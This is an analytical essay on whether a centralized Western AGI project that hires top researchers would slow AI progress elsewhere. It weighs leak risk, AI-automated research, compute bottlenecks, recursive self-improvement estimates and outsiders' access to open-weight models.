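Training methods are harder to protect than models. A frontier model's parameters take up a lot of storage, and MacAskill's plan would encrypt them and divide them among the founding members, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the members agreed. A method can't be protected this way, because researchers have to know it to do their jobs. Scher points out that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge. GRPO's central calculation, for example, fits on one line, and a researcher could explain it in a casual conversation.

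Hiring more people makes a leak more likely. If each employee has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of leaking something important, the chance that at least one of them does is 63% a year with 1,000 employees and over 99% with 5,000. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) makes a similar point about information security in general. Merging several projects leaves fewer systems to defend, and a single project could spend more on defending them. But other risks grow with the number of people and buildings, and a single project would attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the Manhattan Project's bomb design to the Soviet Union despite the project's wartime security.

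The project could limit leaks by assigning less sensitive work to the recruits it trusts least, which would still stop them from helping outsiders. But ambitious researchers would soon notice that the project was keeping them from important work, and the best of them would probably leave.

### Whether a stronger project would leak more progress than it prevents

A project with most of the best researchers and chips might discover new methods much faster than the field does now. If some of these methods leaked, outsiders could end up progressing faster than if the project had never hired anyone. The table shows what share of the project's progress would have to reach outsiders to cancel the slowdown. For example, if outsiders progress at 70% of their old speed, they lose 0.3 years of progress every year. If the project moves twice as fast as outsiders used to, 15% of its progress would have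 to reach them to make up that loss.

| Outside speed after hiring | Project at half the old outside speed | Project at the same speed | Project at twice the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 30% | 15% | 8% |
| 70% | 60% | 30% | 15% |

So it matters a lot whether centralization speeds up research. According to Forethought's note on a single Western project, this is unclear. Combining all the West's compute would speed the project up, but a single project would probably be more bureaucratic, and having fewer independent teams might reduce innovation. China might also respond by centralizing its own research, or by trying to slow the American project, for example with a blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips come from. Faster Chinese progress would work directly against the hiring strategy, which is meant to reduce research effort outside the project.

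The shares in the table are too low in one respect, because they are calculated as if every leaked method were new and fully useful to outsiders. Outsiders would have found some of the methods themselves. Others would be scale-dependent innovations, which help less in small training runs, and a project with most of the world's chips would probably discover many of these. But as with o1, outsiders may only need to know that something works, not how, and a single employee could tell them that.

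If the project's security were like that of today's AI companies, it seems quite likely that enough would leak to cancel a 15% slowdown. Scher doubts that such security would keep out a well-resourced state, and the states most able to steal the project's methods also have the chips to use them. With security closer to that of a nuclear weapons laboratory, leaks would probably undo only part of the slowdown. But that kind of security would make recruiting harder and slow the project's own research. A slower project would at least have less to leak, and during the pauses that MacAskill wants it to be able to take, it would produce almost nothing new worth stealing.

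## Whether AI-assisted research replaces the missing researchers

A project can control people's research by employing them, but this stops working if AI systems do the research, because outsiders can run as many copies of a model as their chips allow. Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would become "far less effective" once AI can automate AI research. The same applies to hiring them. Scher says that AI systems doing research are much harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they are small models running on consumer hardware.

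So the hiring argument holds only if AI is a poor substitute for top researchers throughout the race. That depends on what AI can do and which AI systems outsiders can get.

### What AI can do in research now

AI does best on tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. On METR's tasks, which were mostly software, the longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a harder set of checkable tasks, and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation problems, the models usually do at least as well as the skilled people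 METR tested.

AI companies now use agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) for much of their daily research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that in mid-August, agents used by the company's research staff ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the human total.

According to OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026), agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day.

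Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and presumably keep those they expect an agent to fail, so the 46% figure does not measure AI's share of OpenAI's research. Agents also need more supervision on longer tasks. OpenAI found that people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

AI can also find useful improvements if there is a good way to score them. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, agents have recently beaten the previous best results on some optimisation problems. In the test results that AI companies publish with their models, the models generally do better on such problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, though the models still fail most complex debugging problems. This suggests AI can replace skilled people on problems where someone has already decided what to measure and testing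 an idea takes little time and compute. Much of the work on training methods at small scale is like that. The speed contest that produced Muon, for example, has a single score, and each run takes a couple of minutes on one server.

The best evidence on a whole company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

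Under the earlier model, if λ is 0.5 and algorithmic progress sped up by the same 1.7 times, AI was multiplying Anthropic's research effort by 1.7², or about 2.9. Outsiders who gained as much from AI could lose 65% of their research effort and still progress as fast as they would have with all their people and no AI. Across METR's range, this figure varies from about 34% to 83%.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, part of the speed-up comes from knowing how to use AI in research, which outsiders wouldn't get just by downloading a model.

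### Whether AI has research taste

Outsiders who lost the researchers with the best taste would need AI to replace their judgement, but AI seems much weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of these tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

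Part of the reason is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It is harder to use where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, and Newsroom America cites the choice of a new research direction as an example.

However, METR's two tasks are only indirect evidence about the research that matters here, on making models more capable. Nobody can quickly check whether a philosophical argument is sound or a new test of AI systems will prove useful, but someone with an idea for a better optimizer can train a small model and look at the loss. An AI system with poor research taste could try a thousand such ideas and keep the few that worked. Developers could also use the results to train models to choose better experiments, which is much harder to do for philosophical arguments.

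Trying everything only works if each trial takes little compute. A researcher who wants to know whether a method still helps in a very large model can test only a few candidates, without being sure they are the right ones. Outsiders with few chips have to start narrowing their options sooner, so poor judgement in their AI would hurt them more than it would hurt a company with plenty of compute.

There is also some evidence that AI is good at choosing research directions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a comparison by Favaro and Clark at Anthropic, in which Claude models and human researchers made decisions about AI research. Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. This is closer to the question than METR's tasks, since the decisions were about AI research. But beating a typical researcher 64%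 of the time doesn't show that AI can replace the best one in a thousand, and Anthropic was testing its own product. The paper also cites two studies with mixed results. Si and colleagues found that AI-generated ideas for AI research got high ratings relative to human ones, while Trehan and Chopra found that AI had weaknesses in both taste and execution.

Today's models can probably replace many of the people who carry out research but few of those who direct it. This fits OpenAI's own account, in which its staff still set research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write.

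### Whether AI replaces top researchers or makes them more valuable

The simplest way for outsiders to recover is for AI to increase the quantity of their research effort. If hiring cuts that effort to 20% of its original level and AI then multiplies what is left by five, they recover fully whatever the value of λ, because 0.2 × 5 = 1.

Even if AI restores outsiders' earlier rate of progress, the hiring may still have slowed them, because they would have had the AI anyway and might have progressed much faster with all their researchers. The slowdown is the difference between their actual rate of progress and the rate they would have reached without the hiring. Its size depends on how AI adds to research effort.

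AI may substitute for human researchers by adding to their number, in which case losing some people makes little difference when AI does most of the work. Or it may multiply what each person can do. Epoch AI expects the biggest gains to go to people with deep research intuition and experience of managing research, as more of the job becomes managing "an army of Claudes". A researcher who used to supervise five people can now supervise a hundred agents, so their choice of direction, good or bad, affects more work.

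The next table compares these cases using invented numbers. The project hires the top 1,000 of 20,000 researchers, and each of those 1,000 contributes 20 times as much as an average colleague. If the project hired nobody, total effort in every case with AI would be about five times today's. Speeds are relative to today's and are calculated with λ at 0.5 and no limit from chips.

| What AI does | Outside speed without hiring | Outside speed after hiring | Share of speed kept |
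|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0x | 0.7x | 70% |
| Adds AI researchers worth four times all human effort | 2.2x | 2.1x | 95% |
| Makes everyone 5x as productive | 2.2x | 1.6x | 70% |
| Makes the top 1,000 8x as productive and everyone else 2x | 2.3x | 1.0x | 44% |

Hiring barely slows outsiders if AI purely substitutes for researchers, but it slows them by more than half if AI helps the best researchers most. Even then, outsiders progress about as fast as they do today. So if AI raises research effort this much, the project can't expect hiring alone to push outside progress below its current rate, and can at best keep that rate from doubling.

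Current evidence fits a mixture of these cases. AI substitutes for people in writing code, running experiments and watching training runs, which makes the people who choose the experiments more valuable. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become the main bottlenecks.

Spending on AI also varies a lot between researchers. In August the median OpenAI researcher used over $600 of AI a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. This could be because some people are much better at directing agents, or because they have more repetitive work to delegate.

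An experiment could test whether AI multiplies good judgement or substitutes for it. A company could give its best researchers and its average ones the same agents and chips, and compare their results with those of similar people working without AI. The gap between the best and average researchers should be wider with AI if AI multiplies good judgement, and narrower if AI substitutes for it, because everyone would have the same AI judgement to draw on.

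In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to different models and gave everyone the same research task. This method could test whether AI makes up for missing researchers if it also compared people of different ability. But the task would have to reward choosing a good direction, and the pilot's task, speeding up a script, mostly tests execution.

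The answer could also change within a few years. Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly an AI that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world if it could have only one. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. If either date is about right, top researchers could be very valuable to outsiders this year but worth little to them in two years. This timing is a problem for the project, because agreeing on a treaty and recruiting people would probably take a year or more.

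### When experiments are the bottleneck

Extra researchers, human or AI, are of limited use if they have to wait for chips. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes a hypothetical case that five current or former researchers at leading AI companies considered in March 2024. Each employee of their company would get 30 AI copies with the same skills, and each copy would think 30 times as fast as a person. The amount of thinking would increase 900-fold, while compute would keep growing as before.

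Most of the five said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. They guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, which is a large speed-up but far less than 900 times. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so more thinking would not produce an enormous speed-up.

These guesses can also be used to estimate how much the hiring would slow outsiders. If 900 times as much labour doubles the speed of progress, speed is proportional to labour to the power of 0.10, since 900^0.10 is about 2. If it makes progress 20 times faster, the power is 0.44. Losing 80% of their labour would then slow outsiders to 85% of their old speed in the first case and 49% in the second. In either case, they would regain their old speed if AI multiplied their remaining labour by five. So if chips are the main bottleneck, outsiders' speed depends less on both the researchers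 they lose and the labour AI adds.

Only five people answered, well before agents were doing much research. The powers are probably also too low for the hiring question, because they average over a huge increase in labour, and the first few extra researchers surely help more than the 900th. But according to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic in October 2026 that would stop progress from accelerating further. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, and the company has far more chips than most outsiders would have.

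AI researchers also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. Outsiders with a fixed number of chips might use a third of them to run AI researchers, leaving two-thirds for experiments. In the middle case from earlier (σ = 1, with compute providing two-thirds of research effort), the AI would have to make their labour 2.25 times as effective to make up for the lost experiments. If their staff were also cut to 20%, the AI would have to make the remaining labour about 11 times as effective to offset both losses, compared with five times if it took no chips from experiments.

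The researchers Forethought interviewed thought that AI could get more out of limited compute by catching subtle bugs, ending failing experiments early and choosing better experiments. They disagreed about how much this would help. One said that people are already good at choosing experiments, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could be. Another suggested that a few experiments produce most of the value, so choosing more like those would help a lot.

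They expected small experiments to gain more than large ones, because writing the code usually takes longer than running it. This should help outsiders, who would mostly run small experiments. But some methods fail in small models and work in large ones. Training on human feedback, for example, may do nothing for GPT-2 even though it works for GPT-3 and GPT-4. Cheap AI labour would let outsiders try many more small ideas, but they still wouldn't know which ones to use in a large model.

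Whether AI can replace the missing researchers also depends on the kind of improvement needed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that AI will probably help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, and that some of these can yield only limited gains. If a program uses chips at 50% of their full capacity, optimisation can at most double its speed. Similarly, if training has two steps that each use half of the compute, and AI cuts the compute for one of them 100-fold, training still needs 50.5% of the original compute. Outsiders who need a 100-fold gain would have to improve both steps, and the harder one might need the missing researchers.

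### Whether AI research could keep accelerating on its own

Hiring would matter least if AI outside the project could keep improving itself faster and faster without more people or chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this a self-sustaining acceleration and estimates how close AI companies are to it. Better algorithms produce better models, which do more research and find still better algorithms. Progress accelerates if this loop outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

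Tom Cunningham and the paper's other authors measure models with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale. One ECI point is about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. The loop is strong enough if

(λ/β) × *p* × 6.5 > 1

where *p* is the proportional gain in research effort from a model that is one point better. The 6.5 comes from data on how ECI scores rise with training compute, and it means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues take λ/β to be about 1, in which case research effort has to double whenever efficiency doubles just to keep progress steady. The 4.5 extra points must therefore double research effort, which works out at about 15% per point.

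Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. In early 2025 it wasn't clear that AI made engineers faster at all. Since then the best Claude models have gained 16 points, and Anthropic's engineers have reported being four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain, so the true average could be well below 9%. If the gain were twofold, for example, the average would be about 4% per point.

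By this estimate, AI research isn't sustaining its own acceleration yet, and outsiders still need people or chips to keep up their speed. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had doubled, but Anthropic was adding chips at the same time, so the finding doesn't contradict the estimate.

The estimate leaves little safety margin, however. It is an average over nearly two years, and the gain per point has been rising. The threshold also depends heavily on how fast efficiency has been growing. If efficiency grew 10x a year, as in Ho's best guess, while research effort tripled, λ/β would be 2.1 instead of 1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%. The 9% would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Its authors call the calculation very rough, and it can't rule out that outsiders will soon be able to accelerate without adding people.

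Outsiders would probably reach that point later than the project. Many past improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones, and the paper's appendix gives an extreme example in which a model's capability is

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. Better algorithms help only until *A* reaches *T*, after which capability is stuck at *T*². In this example, a group with a hundredth of the project's compute would get stuck at one ten-thousandth of the project's maximum. Real progress is unlikely to stop so abruptly, but AI researchers alone may not take a group with few chips very far.

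### Who has the AI

Outsiders already have capable AI that the project can't take back. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best public ones. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A model that took 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. MacAskill's plan would require testing newly trained models to make sure they could not automate AI research, but people would still have the models they had already downloaded.

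Running one copy of a model is much easier than running enough copies to replace a research department. As of the November report, OpenAI's median researcher was using about $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days, that is $600,000 a year, or twelve times a postdoc's pay. An open-weight model would probably cost less to run, but a university still couldn't afford similar usage for all its researchers. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, roughly estimates that AI companies run their models with 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do.

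The companies are also shifting their chips towards AI-assisted research. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. As AI does more of the research, research effort depends less on who employs the best people and more on who has the chips. This weakens the argument that hiring top researchers would slow progress elsewhere, but it isn't necessarily bad for the project, which would have most of the world's chips anyway.

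The project would also have better models than outsiders. AI companies already use models they haven't released, and Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's acceleration is much clearer when those models are included. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump when Claude Mythos appeared. Outsiders who rely on public models may therefore be getting less help from AI than METR's estimate for Anthropic implies.

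In a METR pilot, participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task with an easily measured result, and the advantage could be smaller for research that depends more on judgement or on waiting for experiments.

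If the same gap applied to all research work, limiting outsiders to the older model would reduce their effective labour by 44%, since 1/1.8 is 56%. That is near the top of the earlier range of 21% to 51% of research effort removed by hiring 1,000 of the best researchers. The project could withhold its best model without persuading anyone to move or paying any salaries, although it would give up the income from selling that model. It would also have to keep withholding its best model, because outsiders would keep improving their own, and each improvement would make up for some of the people they had lost.
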